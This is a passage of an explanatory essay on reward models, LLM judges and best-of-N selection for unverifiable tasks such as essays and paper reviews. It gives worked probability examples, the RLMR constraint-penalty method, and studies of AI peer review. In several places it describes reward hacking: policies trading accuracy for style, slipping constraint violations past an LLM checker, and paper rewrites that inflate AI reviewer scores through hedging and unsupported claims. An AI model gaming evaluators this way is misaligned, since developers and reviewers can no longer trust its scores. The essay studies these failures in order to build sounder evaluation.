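A pass/fail checker that misses the same fault does less harm. If it passes every essay and the developer picks one at random, the chance of an invented source stays at 1% for any N. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a general formula for selection with a pass/fail judge. As N grows, accuracy levels off at the judge's precision, the share of passing responses that are correct.

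Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to a maths problem are correct, and the checker passes 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 90 correct and 45 wrong ones pass, so 67% of the passing answers are correct. Choosing an answer that passes raises accuracy from 10% with one answer to 60% with 16, and towards 67% as the developer draws more. A passing answer is equally likely to be correct whether the developer draws 16 or 16,000, provided the policy stays the same. Training the policy against the checker can lower that likelihood by making wrong answers that pass more common.

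A developer using a preference score can get some of the same protection by not always taking the top response. In the invented-source example, picking at random from the ten highest-scoring essays out of 100 would return an essay with an invented source about 10% of the time instead of 63%. However, the honest essays it returned would be of lower quality on average.

The example illustrates what an average can hide, but not what usually happens. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome of best-of-N depends on how good the top-ranked responses actually are. In the paper's model, quality keeps rising with N if errors are normally distributed. If extreme errors are somewhat more common, quality levels off, and if they are much more common, it falls back to that of a random response. Even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than choosing at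 random if they are largest for bad responses.

The researchers found such failures to be rare in real sets of candidates, and all of them occurred in code generation. This is reassuring, but the tasks were verifiable, so the researchers could tell when the highest-scoring response was bad. A similar failure in fiction would be much harder to notice.

A judge can also fail simply by giving tied scores. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four its top score. Breaking the tie at random gives an average quality of 0.74, the same as choosing without the judge. The judge could still agree well with people overall if it distinguishes good responses to one prompt from bad responses to another.

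*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of AI research agents are worse at picking a verified reference from among four to seven flawed alternatives than at picking it over just one. Part of the drop is due to chance, since a random guess is right half the time with two candidates and at most a fifth of the time with five or more. Even so, a developer who plans to use a judge for best-of-N should test it on sets of N candidates rather than only on pairs.

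### Checks inside an unverifiable task

No program can say whether an essay is good, but it can check some of what the essay contains. Suppose the prompt asks for a case of at most 800 words for a lower speed limit on Mill Road:

- **Constraints.** A program counts the words.
- **Quotations.** A program searches the cited council report for each quoted sentence.
- **Facts.** A program or a person compares the injury figures with the county's records.
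- **Single steps.** If the essay says that a fall from 12 injuries to 5 is more than half, a calculation confirms it. Whether results on Station Road are enough to justify a change on Mill Road is still a matter of judgement.

The simplest way to combine these checks with a style score is to average the two. The last row below shows the average of the share of checks passed and the style score divided by 10.

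| | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Within 800 words | yes | yes |
| Quotations are genuine | yes | yes |
| Figures match the records | yes | no |
| Calculations are correct | yes | yes |
| Style score out of 10 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Average of style and checks | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Essay B wins despite its false figure, because one failed check lowers the score only as much as losing 2.5 points of style. A policy that can improve its style more easily than its accuracy will trade accuracy for style. Giving the checks more weight would increase the penalty for a false figure, but unless the weight is large enough, good style could still offset it.

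If each check is a separate condition, essay B is rejected, and the style score only ranks the essays that pass. A style score inflated by bias can then no longer make up for a false figure. But an essay without any figures can't fail the check on figures, so the developer also needs to require evidence, and a judge has to decide whether that evidence is relevant.

The Step 3.5 Flash developers use such a condition, giving zero reward to responses with fabricated citations. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a similar approach with averaging. Its example is a request for an advertising slogan of at most 15 words. The writing reward model gives 9.0 to a slogan that breaks the rules and 8.9 to one that follows them, so choosing by the writing score alone would select the wrong slogan.

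For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. An LLM lists the prompt's constraints and checks each response against them. A response that breaks any constraint loses a penalty, which the researchers recalculate for each group so that every offender ends up below the average:

penalty = (n × (v + γ) − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

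Here n is the number of responses, k is the number that break a constraint, v is the highest score among those k, and γ is how far below the average they must fall. Suppose three responses score 8, 7 and 4, and the first breaks a constraint. With γ = 1, the penalty is (3 × 9 − 19) / 2 = 4. Subtracting it from the first score leaves 4, 7 and 4, with an average of 5, so training reinforces only the second response. If every response breaks a constraint, the researchers discard the group.

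The table shows their results for a model with 32 billion parameters. LLM judges scored the responses on WritingBench, while IFEval uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions such as word counts.

| Reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
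| Penalty, without extra filtering | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| Penalty, with extra filtering | 7.93 | 86.7% |

The paper's text gives 6.35 instead of 7.05 for the writing score alone. The IFEval results are the most convincing, because they don't depend on another model's scores. The advantage in writing quality is less clear, because the lead over averaging on WritingBench shrinks from 0.80 to 0.21 without the extra filtering. That filtering discards groups in which all scores are very high or very low, and groups in which every response breaks a constraint.

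People also compared responses to 200 prompts, with ties allowed. The full method won 45.5% of comparisons with the writing-only policy and 33.5% of those with the averaging policy. The abstract reports a higher win rate, 72.75%, presumably because it treats ties differently. The experiment supports treating constraints as conditions, but it didn't test separate checks on quotations or facts. The constraint checker is also a language model, so a policy could learn to get responses past it that violate the constraints.

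### Testing a score for a particular use

Readers should judge the texts that the score selects or that a trained policy writes. In the example of invented sources, someone who checks ten random essays has only a 10% chance of finding an essay with invented sources, but ten essays that each scored highest among 100 would almost certainly include several. The readers shouldn't have supplied the training labels, and they shouldn't know which texts the score selected.

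The number of readings limits what such a test can establish. If readers prefer the selected essay in 60% of 200 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67%. If they find no invented sources in 200 selected essays, the true share of essays with invented sources could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Comparing two texts that differ in one feature can show what the score responds to. For example, a developer could replace a correct injury figure with a false one and check whether the score falls. AI peer review allows a larger test of this kind, because a rewrite can change a paper's wording without changing its results. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) took 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They gave a language model each paper with its AI review and had it rewrite the text without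 any new experiments.

Rewriting papers raised their AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and AI reviewers, and cost about $0.25 per paper. The rewrites added hedging and emphasis, and the more substantive changes were mostly interpretations that the results didn't support. Some rewrites may still have made a paper clearer, which a reviewer could reasonably reward. Blind human ratings of both versions would show how much of the increase was deserved.

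A second judge can expose a policy that has learned to game the first, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence that quality has improved. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in response to an AI reviewer and can run new experiments. The best revision of each of 30 papers scored 6.53 on average, compared with 5.37 for the originals. Scores from a different AI reviewer also rose, and *AppliedScientist* treats this as proof that the papers really improved.

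Higher scores from AI reviewers don't prove that the revised papers are better, though they may be. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Their rewrites also raised scores from reviewers built on models from two companies. Picking the highest-scoring revision of each paper inflates the average too. If a reviewer's scores for the same paper vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of five scores will be about 0.6 above the average by luck alone.

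Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. They argue that different people's errors partly cancel out, while AI reviewers tend to make the same errors, so one rewriting strategy can work on all the AI reviewers.

How well AI scores match human decisions depends on the setting. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. On 8,015 ICLR papers with both AI and human reviews, the AUC was 0.71 for the AI reviews and 0.82 for the human ones. The comparison probably favours the humans, since most papers had more human reviews to average. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers, reports an AUC of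 0.78. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, a panel of AI reviewers tended to rank accepted drafts above rejected ones but couldn't predict acceptance. Such a score might help an author compare drafts, but conferences shouldn't use it to decide which papers to accept.

A review can be useful even if its score is unreliable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the humans but made more factual errors. An author can check each point and ignore the wrong ones, but a policy trained on the score would learn from the errors too.

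NeurIPS is running an experiment that randomly assigns its 2026 reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended help from a language model, or with structured help. Senior reviewers assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. The experiment can show whether AI help improves human reviews, but not whether an AI score could replace them.

Developers should also report how often a score is right. For example, writers agreed with the reward model trained on professional edits much more often when its scores for the two texts were far apart. A developer could use the score only for those pairs and send the others to a reader. The developer would need to measure agreement again after training the policy, because its new texts may differ from those the writers judged.
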